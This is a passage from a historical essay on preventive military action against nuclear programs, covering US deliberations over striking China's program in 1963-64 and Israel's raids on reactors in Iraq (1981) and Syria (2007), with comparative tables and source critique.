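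Kennedy publicly declared on June 10 that the United States "will never start a war," a pledge Bacevich quotes in *Tailors to the Emperor*. Five weeks later he cabled Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test-ban talks in Moscow, asking him to find out what Khrushchev thought about "limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development" and whether Khrushchev would take action himself or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant a military strike, and some doubt that Kennedy had anything specific in mind.

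Khrushchev was not interested. He played down the quarrel with Beijing, denied that a Chinese bomb would threaten Moscow, and predicted that having one would make China more restrained. Burr and Richelson think he could not have discussed moves against a fellow communist state without serious political trouble at home. The Joint Chiefs had also misread the relationship. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), a collection of the documents, notes that the Chiefs still thought Moscow was better placed than Washington to influence Beijing.

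### Plans for a raid

After the refusal in Moscow, officials considered acting without the Soviet Union. On July 31, 1963, Assistant Secretary of Defense William Bundy, McGeorge's brother, asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan for a conventional air attack that would set the Chinese program back as far as possible. The plan they finished in mid-December required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Officials apparently did not pursue that suggestion.

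The other possible partner was the Nationalist government on Taiwan, which still hoped to retake the mainland. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington and asked for transport and technical help for a commando raid. McGeorge Bundy said the United States was "very interested" in anything that might delay the Chinese program, but he worried about setting off a major war or pushing Beijing back toward Moscow.

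Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou, and whether the Chinese would shoot them down. Chiang answered that CIA officials had called the operation feasible the day before. Kennedy, who had approved the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, said he wanted no more operations based on hope. The two governments agreed only to set up a group to study raids, and any operation would need approval from the top leaders of both.

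These plans targeted Baotou on the basis of faulty intelligence. American analysts believed that it held a reactor making plutonium, because every earlier nuclear power had used plutonium in its first test. That autumn the United States tried to have a Nationalist pilot fly a spy plane with an infrared camera over the site to see whether the reactor was running and therefore too dangerous to bomb, but the flight failed. Baotou actually made a uranium compound used in the enrichment process, and China's first bomb was to use enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Even a successful raid on Baotou would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

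### Robert Johnson's case against a strike

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, concluded in an October 1963 study that a Chinese nuclear force would not change the real balance of power in Asia. American weapons could devastate China, while China could not reach the United States, so China was most unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless its own territory came under serious attack. Its leaders would gain prestige and might frighten some neighbors, but Johnson thought American reassurance could deal with that. Robert Komer, a White House aide, told McGeorge Bundy that if China was going to remain cautious, there was less reason to attack it.

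Robert Johnson then studied the attack itself in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (April 1964), which drew on the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA. His superior, Walt Rostow, described the paper as the broad consensus of the officials who had discussed it. Johnson concluded that a Chinese nuclear capability was not important enough to justify great political damage or high military risks.

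Johnson estimated that a successful attack would put China's plants out of operation for perhaps four or five years. The delay would be worthwhile only if something fundamental changed in the meantime, and he could not see what would. Otherwise the United States would have to decide whether to bomb again under worse conditions. Stopping China for longer would mean destroying its research laboratories and probably killing its scientists and engineers. Laboratories have no distinctive shape, so they are hard to identify in photographs, and attacking researchers would be even harder to defend politically than bombing the plants.

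Even a delay of four or five years depended on finding every plant. The United States knew of Baotou and of Lanzhou, which Johnson described as incomplete, and suspected that there were plants in two other areas. More photography would help, but he expected doubts about small reactors to persist. If an attack missed a plant and China then tested a bomb, Washington would have suffered all the political damage for a "half-finished" effort.

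An early strike made more military sense, because once China had weapons, an attacker would also have to destroy airfields and missile sites. But an early strike would be the hardest for the United States to justify. Johnson thought other countries might accept an attack on the plants if it answered a major Chinese invasion of a neighbor, but he considered such an invasion the least likely thing for China to do. An attack without that justification might lead China to hit Taiwan, and Washington would then have to either widen the fighting or let its ally be hit without responding. Such an attack would also undercut American officials, who were telling Asians that a Chinese bomb would not matter much.

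He thought secret action was better politically, but he was not sure it would work. He accepted that a hundred-man team dropped from the air might briefly overpower the guards at one plant and wreck some equipment before the Chinese killed the team. The Nationalist government was already sending such teams on missions with almost no chance of survival. But a raid on one site would alert all the others, so the teams would have to strike every site at once. China might also say nothing and make superficial repairs, leaving American analysts unable to tell from photographs whether a reactor still worked.

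Johnson's judgment that China would be cautious mattered more to his conclusion than any of these difficulties. If a Chinese bomb had threatened the survival of the United States, a four-year delay might have been very valuable. Several officials thought he had underrated the danger. McGeorge Bundy and an aide complained that a summary of his work "defused the issue too much."

### The decision and the test

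In late August 1964, satellite photographs of Lop Nur in western China showed a tower and instruments of the kind used for a nuclear test. CIA analysts agreed that the site might be ready within two months. They still expected no test before the end of the year, because they thought China did not have enough plutonium.

On September 15 Rusk, McGeorge Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone met at the State Department. They decided it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action." An attack on the plants would be possible only if the United States and China were already fighting. They also agreed to ask the Soviet Union again about joint steps, including possible preventive military action. President Lyndon Johnson approved all of this the same day.

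Ten days later Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. Burr and Richelson treat this answer as having effectively settled the argument. When Richard Helms, a senior CIA official, raised the subject of an attack that month, White House staff told him to keep his mouth shut.

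On October 15 the CIA's scientists wrote that a test could come at any time and would probably come within six to eight months. China exploded its first bomb the next day. Analysis of the debris surprised American experts by showing that the bomb contained enriched uranium. Lanzhou had been producing suitable material since January, three months before Johnson called the plant incomplete.

The debate continued after the test. President Johnson appointed a committee on the spread of nuclear weapons under a former Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric. On December 14 one of its staff, George Rathjens, circulated a critique of Robert Johnson's work. Rathjens assumed the worst about what China might do, and argued that even a small Chinese force would be dangerous because the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities. He also thought Robert Johnson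 had given too little weight to the possibility that destroying the Chinese plants might discourage other countries from building bombs. He wanted the government to consider direct action, or at least to discuss it with Moscow. According to a 2014 update to the Burr and Richelson collection, Gilpatric was interested in rolling back the Chinese program, but other members opposed it and the final report omitted the idea.

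Johnson and Rathjens disagreed most sharply about the effect of a small arsenal. Johnson compared the total damage each side could do, and by that measure the United States had an overwhelming advantage. Rathjens asked how much damage the United States could stand, since quite a small force may deter a rich country with a few very large cities.

### The reasons for restraint

The same reasons come up in both cases, though with different weight.

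| Reason | Soviet Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retaliation | National Security Council, 1950: Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia | LeMay's memo, 1963: strong prospects of retaliation and escalation; Johnson, 1964: an attack on Taiwan |
| Incomplete intelligence | Not among the arguments against war in the 1950 paper | Johnson, 1964: no assurance of having found every plant |
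| Small expected effect | Joint Chiefs' committee, 1949: bombing seventy cities would not bring defeat | Johnson, 1964: four or five years' delay at best |
| Allies and world opinion | National Security Council, 1950: ruin of Western Europe, and doubts there about the war's justice | LeMay's memo, 1963: hard to justify abroad; Johnson, 1964: an attack would look provocative and racist |
| Morality | National Security Council, 1950: a surprise attack would be corrosive; Ridgway, 1954: contrary to American principles | Only hinted at: Johnson, 1964, feared that the case for attack would look inadequate "to ourselves and others" |

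Morality was much more prominent in deliberations about the Soviet program than in those about the Chinese one. One likely reason is that the 1949 and 1950 plans for striking the Soviet Union involved killing millions of people, while the plans for China involved a few remote industrial sites. Officials discussing China mostly treated right and wrong as a matter of what other governments would think. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, did make a moral argument during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when he called an attack on the Soviet missile bases in Cuba "Pearl Harbor in reverse," but he was not discussing China's program.

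The doubts about intelligence apply mainly to the Chinese case, because it was the only one in which officials had a limited strike in mind. A narrower strike depends more on complete knowledge of the program, whereas a commander who plans to bomb seventy cities does not need to know which building holds the centrifuges or the reactor.

Neither the 1950 paper's case against war nor Johnson's 1964 study mentions damage to the American economy. Both emphasize doubts about whether an attack would work. The files don't show whether Kennedy would have held back if a fully successful strike had been possible and the only objections had been retaliation and world opinion.

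President Johnson had further reasons that do not appear in these papers. He was running for re-election as the candidate of peace against the hawkish Barry Goldwater, and the vote was seven weeks away when his advisers met. He was also determined to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. Burr and Richelson think this aversion to a wider war mattered most and say the election's influence is impossible to weigh. Johnson did approve the approach to Moscow during the campaign, though he may have expected it to fail.

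### What officials feared and what followed

Predictions of how China would act once it had nuclear weapons varied widely within the government. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs expected it to be more "truculent and militant" and thought its neighbors would move to accommodate it. Analysts at RAND and in the State Department's intelligence bureau expected continued caution. The Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs was the most alarmed, warning in early October 1964 that by 1980 the United States might have to reckon with 100 million American deaths whenever a serious conflict with China threatened, according to Burr.

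The cautious forecasts were much more accurate. On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Most Asian governments reacted calmly, though the news shocked Chiang Kai-shek, who demanded an attack on the mainland's nuclear plants. In 1965 American naval intelligence thought China would be able to hit Hawaii with submarine-launched missiles within a few years, and navy officials proposed sinking the first such submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. By then its relations with the United States had been transformed. In 1969 the Soviet Union, rather than the United States, threatened China's nuclear program. President Nixon saw the Chinese bomb as a reason for a new approach to Beijing, which he visited in 1972.

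Fears about the spread of nuclear weapons were better founded. Japan never built a bomb, but India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1974. China later gave important help to Pakistan's program. Rathjens was therefore right that a Chinese bomb would affect other countries' decisions, although a strike that delayed it by four or five years might have done little to reduce that effect.

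Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done "far more harm than good." They are probably right, but "undoubtedly" is too strong for a claim about an attack that never happened. Restraint turned out well, helped by the worsening Soviet-Chinese quarrel and by an American nuclear force that China could not hope to match. The record more strongly supports a narrower point, that Kennedy concluded a Chinese bomb would be intolerable before anyone had analyzed what China would do with it, and that the careful analysis done later was closer to the truth.

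### What archives can show

In a 1988 book, McGeorge Bundy dismissed the White House discussions of preventive action as "talk, not serious planning or real intent." Documents released since then contradict him on planning, since they show that officials ordered and received a plan for an air attack, approached Moscow more than once, and set up a joint group with Taiwan. The documents do not establish intent, because a government can plan an operation simply to learn whether it is possible.

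An official risks very little by proposing a strike, so not every paper that lists one should count as a near miss. The study LeMay signed listed a nuclear strike and an invasion of North Korea without recommending either, and a staff officer who leaves an option out may have to explain why. The decision of September 15, 1964, is much better evidence than such papers, because the people who made it had the power to carry it out and a test was clearly coming.

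Early in 1964 Bundy wrote on a memo about preventive action that he was "for it," in Burr and Richelson's transcription, or "for this," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. He may have meant an attack or further study of one. Foster, a colleague of Kennedy's, recalled a year or so after the fact that Kennedy had thought aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants. Kennedy may have been talking through an option he would never have ordered.

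The files also have gaps, which are largest on the most sensitive subjects. The military's covert action study of November 1963 is missing, and details of the work with Taiwan are unavailable. Rusk's calendar for late September 1964 lists two meetings with Dobrynin, but no American record shows whether they discussed China. The official State Department volume left out Foster's remark about an accidental drop, which became public only after researchers asked for a new review of the document. When Burr and Richelson wrote their article, they could read only excerpts and summaries of Robert Johnson's 1964 study, which is now open. An order to keep quiet, like the one Helms received, can also stop officials from recording an interest they still have.

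Johnson's study contains the best arguments against a strike, but that doesn't prove that it changed anyone's mind. The copy in the presidential library has no marks showing that the president or Bundy read it. Rusk did send the president a short summary that called military action undesirable except in response to major Chinese aggression, which is close to what the president's advisers decided in September. But they could have reached that view without the study, since LeMay had given several of the same reasons a year earlier.

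Gavin (2019) writes in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* that good historians embrace uncertainty and context and resist generalizing, which is disappointing for an official who wants to know what to do. Drawing policy lessons is even harder when the event never happened. Burr and Richelson say that nobody will ever know whether Kennedy would have ordered an attack. He probably never saw Robert Johnson's first study, and he died before Johnson finished the second.

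## Israel's strikes on the reactors in Iraq and Syria

Robert Johnson's main practical doubts in 1964 about bombing China's nuclear plants were that the United States might not know where they all were and that China could rebuild them within about five years. Israel had much less reason to worry about unknown sites when it bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, because it had located each program's one essential building. Both raids destroyed their targets, and neither country ever got a bomb. But Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons program, while Syria, as far as anyone has found, did not rebuild.

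### The reactor France sold to Iraq

Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, promising not to make nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By 1971 its government was considering a bomb anyway, according to political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005).

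Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently and could have produced enough for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt Osiris-type research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Engineers use this type of reactor to test how materials and fuels withstand radiation. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon."

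Iraq could have used Osirak to get material for a bomb in two ways. The operators could place ordinary uranium in and around the core, where some of it would turn into plutonium. Or Iraq could take the reactor's fuel, which was already weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 percent. France delivered about 12 kilograms of it in 1980. In Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, Rafael Ofek, a former Israeli intelligence analyst, puts the amount at 13 kilograms and calls it close to enough for one weapon.

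French engineers were also developing a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7 percent, too low for a bomb. France wanted to supply it instead, but Iraq refused. Israeli experts considered the offer a smokescreen, since Caramel was still years from being ready and the reactor could make plutonium with either fuel.

### Israel's decision

Israel tried sabotage first. In April 1979 an explosion in southern France damaged the reactor's core as it awaited shipment to Iraq. Reiter attributes the explosion to Israeli agents and thinks they may also have killed an Egyptian engineer and two Iraqis who worked on the program. French engineers repaired the damage, but Ofek believes the delay was valuable because it let Israel receive new American F-16s, originally meant for Iran, before the reactor was ready.

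In early 1980, Defense Minister Ezer Weizman chose an air attack over a commando raid, then suspended the plan. After Weizman resigned in May, Prime Minister Menachem Begin took over the defense ministry and ordered the air force to resume preparations.

The United States had ample warning of the raid. *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis, 1981), a cable the American ambassador sent to Washington two days after it, recounts his talks with Begin. In July 1980, Begin spent an entire meeting on his fear of an Iraqi bomb and asked President Carter to stop further uranium shipments. Lewis warned Washington that Israel might attack within six months. When Lewis brought a reassuring answer in August, Begin replied, "Israel does not intend to rely on promises."

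In December Lewis told Begin that the United States had "no hard evidence" that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons. But American officials believed that the program was too large for Iraq's apparent needs and that Iraq wanted the option of building a bomb. Israeli and American experts agreed on how far Iraq had progressed and differed only slightly on when it could explode a device. The two governments disagreed mainly about how much risk Israel should accept. Begin reasoned much like an attacker in Debs and Monteiro's model, who needs less evidence when the feared outcome is worse.

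Israeli ministers also disagreed about the plan. The opponents included Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, Interior Minister Yosef Burg and Education Minister Zevulun Hammer. They worried about relations with the United States, according to Time's *Attack*. Agriculture Minister Ariel Sharon and Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir supported Begin. An intelligence report had warned that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small bombs within a year, which was far more alarming than most outside estimates. Begin's side won approval for the plan in October 1980.

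Two Iranian F-4s had already bombed the site on September 30, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran. They did little damage to the reactor, but French and Italian technicians left for several months. Lewis believed that Israel had planned a strike and called it off when Iran struck first. The threat of an Israeli strike revived in early 1981, when the technicians returned and the reactor again approached completion.

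When the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, learned that Begin had scheduled the raid for May 10, the day of the French presidential runoff, he wrote to Begin urging him not to go ahead. Peres expected François Mitterrand to win and make the reactor harmless, and he warned that a raid would leave Israel isolated "as a lonely shrub in the desert," as Time reported. Mitterrand won, but Begin waited only four more weeks before the raid, which left no time to see what the new French president would do.

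### The fuel-loading deadline

Begin's best argument for haste was that the reactor would soon be running, and bombing it then could scatter the radioactive waste in its core. Israeli military intelligence expected Osirak to become "hot" by July 1981. In its statement after the raid, which appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration*, the government gave early July and early September as the possible dates and said that no Israeli government could consider bombing the reactor after that. Ofek writes that officials worried about harm to people nearby and political damage to Israel.

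In terms of Fearon's model, the deadline added a drawback to striking later, which favored striking early. Israel could not wait to attack until Iraq was close to a bomb, because the last acceptable time to strike came years before Iraq could have had one.

Amos Yadlin, who flew one of the F-16s in the 1981 strike on Iraq and headed Israeli military intelligence during the 2007 strike on Syria, describes a dilemma of timing in *The Begin Doctrine*, written for the Israeli research institute INSS. An attack is easy to carry out early, when other countries see little justification for it, but by the time they might accept it, the reactor is running.

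Lewis found Begin's argument about timing credible if one accepted Begin's premise that Iraq was one to three years from a weapons capability and that such a capability would be intolerable. He also suspected other motives, including a wish to frighten Syria into removing missiles from Lebanon. Israel was three weeks from a general election, and Lewis wrote that electoral considerations "were not totally absent."

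### The raid and Resolution 487

On June 7, 1981, eight F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes. Israel lost no aircraft. A French engineer was among the dead, and another afterward inspected the spent-fuel pool, three meters down, by flashlight and saw only broken concrete and water.

Israel's military intelligence directorate recommended claiming that the aircraft were Iranian. Begin overruled it and announced the raid himself, asking later, "What are we, thieves in the night?"

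On June 19 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter but imposed no sanctions. The resolution called on Israel to refrain from such attacks in future. It recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and considered Iraq entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, which Israel has never fully done.

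The United States voted for the UN Security Council resolution condemning the Osirak strike, after working with Iraq on the text, according to The Independent (2021). American officials had also pressed Israel for specific evidence of weapons work at Osirak and received only vague worst-case scenarios. They found nothing to support an Israeli claim that there was a secret bunker beneath the reactor.

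Israel suffered the political damage that Yadin and Burg had feared, but it was short-lived. President Reagan's administration suspended deliveries of further jets but soon softened its position. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* attributes this partly to officials learning that Israel had warned the previous administration. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment." When an IAEA conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials in September 1982, the Americans walked out and did not fully return until February 1983.

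### Would Osirak have given Iraq a bomb?

Many officials later credited the raid with keeping nuclear weapons out of the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making "our job easier." Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that the raid only delayed the program, but just long enough that Iraq never got a bomb.

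This argument holds only if an undamaged Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb by 1991. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made vary enormously. Reiter collected most of them, and the table converts them into numbers of bombs at 5 kilograms each, which is enough only for a sophisticated design.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
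| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | about 8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid, 2004 | 25 kg | about 10 weeks |

The Congressional Research Service was the most skeptical, estimating that a single warhead would take 10 to 30 years. But on Iraq's own figure, a reactor that started in late 1981 could have made 5 kilograms of plutonium by 1984. The reactor's low output alone therefore does not show that the raid was unnecessary. The dispute depends much more on whether anyone would have noticed Iraq making plutonium and stopped it.

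Reiter thinks French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have noticed if Iraq had used the reactor to make plutonium. Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods, weighing up to 20 kilograms each, in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site every day, IAEA inspectors were to come every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have monitored the pool. Making plutonium would also have used up extra fuel, which only France supplied. Once France noticed, it could have shut down the reactor by stopping the shipments.

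The Israeli strategist Shai Feldman, who published an early assessment of the raid in 1982, was among those who doubted the inspections. He could point to Iraq's refusal to admit IAEA inspectors for several months after the Iranian raid, on the grounds that the building was unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed and still had access to the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it. Lewis partly contradicts Reiter. He told Begin in December 1980 that the French technicians still in the Baghdad area had no access to the fuel, though they believed that nobody had tampered with the uranium.

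The French right to keep technicians at the reactor was also due to expire in 1989, two years before the Gulf War.

Inspections therefore gave good but imperfect protection, and much depended on France. Israeli intelligence assumed that French officials would put money first. Later evidence suggests otherwise, since France declined to rebuild Osirak after the raid even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*, a National Security Archive briefing reposted by Shafaq News, mentions secret French measures to prevent an Iraqi weapons program but says it is unclear whether Israel knew of them. If it did not, Israeli leaders may have overestimated the danger because France kept its precautions secret.

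Israel's fears about the enriched fuel were better founded, but the dispute over plutonium has drawn attention away from them. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to build one bomb. It planned to use the 12 kilograms of French uranium, which had survived the raid, together with about 14 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Saddam was clearly willing to seize inspected fuel in an emergency, and the raid had not removed that danger.

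Reiter adds that Iraq could not have finished a weapon by 1991 even with enough plutonium, because its scientists had not yet solved several problems of bomb design, such as the explosive lenses that compress the core. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, says that without the raid Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990. For him to be right, a small team with a small budget would have had to solve problems by 1990 that a much larger team had not solved by 1991. The raid may have prevented Iraq from having a nuclear weapon during the Gulf War, but the evidence for this is weak.

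### What Iraq did after the raid

Critics of the raid go further, arguing that it brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The American political scientist Richard Betts predicted in 1981 that it would increase Arab interest in nuclear weapons, and in his 2006 article "The Osirak Fallacy" he disputed the belief that it had succeeded. The Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer makes the most thorough case in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons program "that did not previously exist." She also finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but left the country on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later.

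She used material that became available only after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, this material shows a program that was basically drifting in 1981, with political support for a weapons option "inconsistent at best." Saddam had kept Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, imprisoned since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition, which is hard to reconcile with a race for the bomb.

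Saddam brought Jafar back to work in September 1981 and later put him in charge of the program. By Jafar's account, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression "without something to deter them with."

Jafar persuaded Saddam Hussein to keep Iraq in the NPT. Leaving would have confirmed the world's suspicions, but if Iraq stayed, it could let inspectors verify that Osirak was in ruins while its scientists worked elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to spread out and disguise their plants, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the building standing.

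According to the most often quoted figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter takes these figures from Hamza and from Jafar's memoir. Hamza is an unreliable source. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had defected, called him a "professional liar," and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with him, concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate.

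The later figures have better support. According to the Middle East Policy Council, David Kay, who led inspections in Iraq, told the US Senate in October 1991 that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had taken part. In 1993 the CIA believed that Iraq still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, according to exportcontrols.info, which adds that the key people probably numbered only a few hundred.

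According to the Middle East Policy Council, the first estimate of the program's total value was about $5 billion, and later estimates doubled it. The $10 billion is therefore probably a total for the whole decade, and comparing it with $400 million exaggerates the growth if the $400 million covers a single year. The growth in staff is a better measure, although the starting figure of 400 still relies on the two Iraqi scientists' account.

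Scientists disagree about whether Iraq was seriously pursuing a bomb before the 1981 raid. Imad Khadduri told Ynetnews that he and his colleagues were "only dabbling" in calculations until the raid, and that an order to build a bomb came soon afterwards. Hamza says Saddam gave such an order in December 1979. Both could be partly right if Saddam wanted a bomb but had not organized a serious effort to build one. Reiter thinks Khadduri overstates his case. The CIA assessment *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) called the raid a significant setback that probably did not change Iraq's long-range ambitions.

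The testimony is fairly good evidence that after the raid the program grew, became secret, and moved to uranium enrichment. It does not show how much of the growth the raid caused. Iraq was already at war with Iran, whose revolution had increased Saddam's interest in a bomb, so he might have expanded the program anyway.

The raid did close the plutonium route. Iraq began planning its own replacement reactor in the mid-1980s but dropped it at the planning stage in 1988 because enrichment had priority for resources, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Tamsett argues that enrichment was so difficult that switching to it delayed the bomb. In August 1990 Iraq had only one working centrifuge, but it had equipment to make more, much of it from West Germany, and secret plans for 1,000. Jafar expected enough material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. Albright estimated enough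 for two bombs by 1995 and three a year from 1997.

Iraq had no bomb in 1991, so the raid looks harmless or helpful if judged at that date. It looks much worse if judged by where the program was heading, and the earlier calculation of delay allows for such a reversal. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program before anyone could find out where it was leading. Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that driving a program underground can also create a false sense of security. Between 1981 and 1991, the countries most worried about Iraq had lost their best means of observing its nuclear work.

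### A secret reactor in Syria

Syria's reactor was a gas-cooled graphite reactor, the kind that France had refused to sell Iraq. It was built with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Syria had not told the IAEA about it, so there were no inspectors or foreign safeguards to rely on.

In March 2007 Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, obtained photographs from inside the building, and Israeli officials showed them to the White House the next month. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. *A Surprise Out of Zion*, a RAND study (Bass 2015), reports that Cheney, by then vice president, favored a strike. National Security Adviser Stephen Hadley, Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice opposed it.

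Bush refused. He explained in his memoirs that American intelligence agencies were confident the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had not found the other plants such a program would need. He was unwilling to attack a sovereign state without confirmation of a weapons program, and proposed instead to expose the reactor and press Syria to dismantle it. The invasion of Iraq four years earlier had made it much harder to act on weak intelligence.

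Olmert decided to act alone, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on September 6, before it had started up. He had consulted Washington first, which Begin had not done before the 1981 raid. Bass credits that consultation with limiting American anger.

### Silence and the long investigation

In 1981 Iraq was fighting Iran, shared no border with Israel and had no missiles that could reach it. Syria in 2007 bordered Israel and had missiles and chemical weapons, so Israeli leaders worried less about the raid than about a war afterwards, and they said nothing in public. Yadlin argues that their silence gave President Bashar al-Assad "room for denial," so he did not have to retaliate or even denounce the attack.

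Yadlin helped run the policy he praises, and Assad had other reasons to keep quiet. He might well have lost a war with Israel. Complaining loudly about the strike would also have drawn attention to the fact that he had broken Syria's agreement with the IAEA by hiding the reactor. Iraq, whose reactor was legal and under inspection, could take its case to the Security Council. Israel's silence probably helped, but it might not have kept a government quiet if that government hadn't been hiding a violation.

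American officials revealed the reactor's purpose in 2008. Syria denied the claim, cleared the site and obstructed the IAEA, which concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The agency's board found Syria in noncompliance that year. Israel acknowledged the raid only in 2018, when Assad was in no position to retaliate.

Inspectors made little further progress until 2024, when they took samples at three places connected with the reactor. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples from one of these places contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Rebels overthrew Assad at the end of 2024, and the new government gave the IAEA unrestricted access. In July 2026 the government reported a site that inspectors had never seen (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

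The Syrian site held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026). Excavation at al-Kibar uncovered a reactor's cooling system, and the IAEA confirmed that Syria had also run a plant to make the fuel. On September 9, the agency's board unanimously closed its investigation, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

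The IAEA also identified a location connected with "planned reprocessing activities," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). A reprocessing plant, which would extract the plutonium, was one of the pieces of evidence American analysts lacked in 2007. The finding makes it considerably more likely than they thought that the reactor was meant for weapons. It does not mean that Bush was wrong to want better evidence, since he could not have known what that evidence would show.

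Bombing the reactor left Syria's fuel intact, as it had in Iraq. Iraq's fuel was already weapons-grade, but Syria's natural uranium rods were useless for a bomb without a reactor, so destroying that one building disabled the whole program. The IAEA has reported no sign that Syria built another reactor.

### Why the outcomes differed

The two programs differed in many ways that might explain why one grew and the other stopped.

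| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor's suitability for weapons | Poor | Good |
| Main supplier | France | North Korea |
| Status before the raid | Declared and inspected | Secret |
| Scientific base | About 400 scientists | Size unknown, with much North Korean help |
| Israel's public position | Claimed the raid at once | Silent until 2018 |
| War afterwards | Already fighting Iran; Gulf War in 1991 | Civil war from 2011 |

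Both countries relied on foreign suppliers, but Iraq found it easier to replace the one it lost. When France would not rebuild Osirak, Iraq bought centrifuge technology in West Germany and uranium ore from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. Syria's main partner was North Korea, which was under heavy sanctions, and the raid and the American disclosures had exposed their cooperation. Few other governments or companies would have wanted to take North Korea's place.

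Iraq also had scientists who could switch to another route to a bomb. After Israel destroyed the reactor, Jafar and his colleagues still had their knowledge, and they turned to enrichment. Syria had at least the skills to run a fuel plant, perhaps with North Korean help, but no public evidence suggests it had a comparable group of scientists who could have designed a second route by themselves.

The raids had opposite effects on secrecy. Inspections at Osirak had given Iraq a reason to be careful, and after the raid its scientists worked at sites that inspectors did not visit. Syria was already hiding its program, and the attack made further concealment harder because the IAEA and foreign intelligence services then knew where to look.

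Yadlin argues that both programs were set back for much longer than any technical estimate would have predicted because later events, especially wars, changed each regime's priorities. Syria's civil war made rebuilding impractical, and the jihadist group Islamic State captured the reactor site. Yadlin suggests that the group might have obtained nuclear material if the reactor had still been there. But nobody could have predicted that in 2007, so it is little help in judging the decision to strike.

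War cannot be the whole explanation. Syria's civil war began in 2011, more than three years after the raid, and no evidence has emerged that Assad tried to rebuild before then. Iraq expanded its program during its eight-year war with Iran. An external threat may make a government want a bomb more, while a rebellion that takes away territory and money makes it harder to build one.

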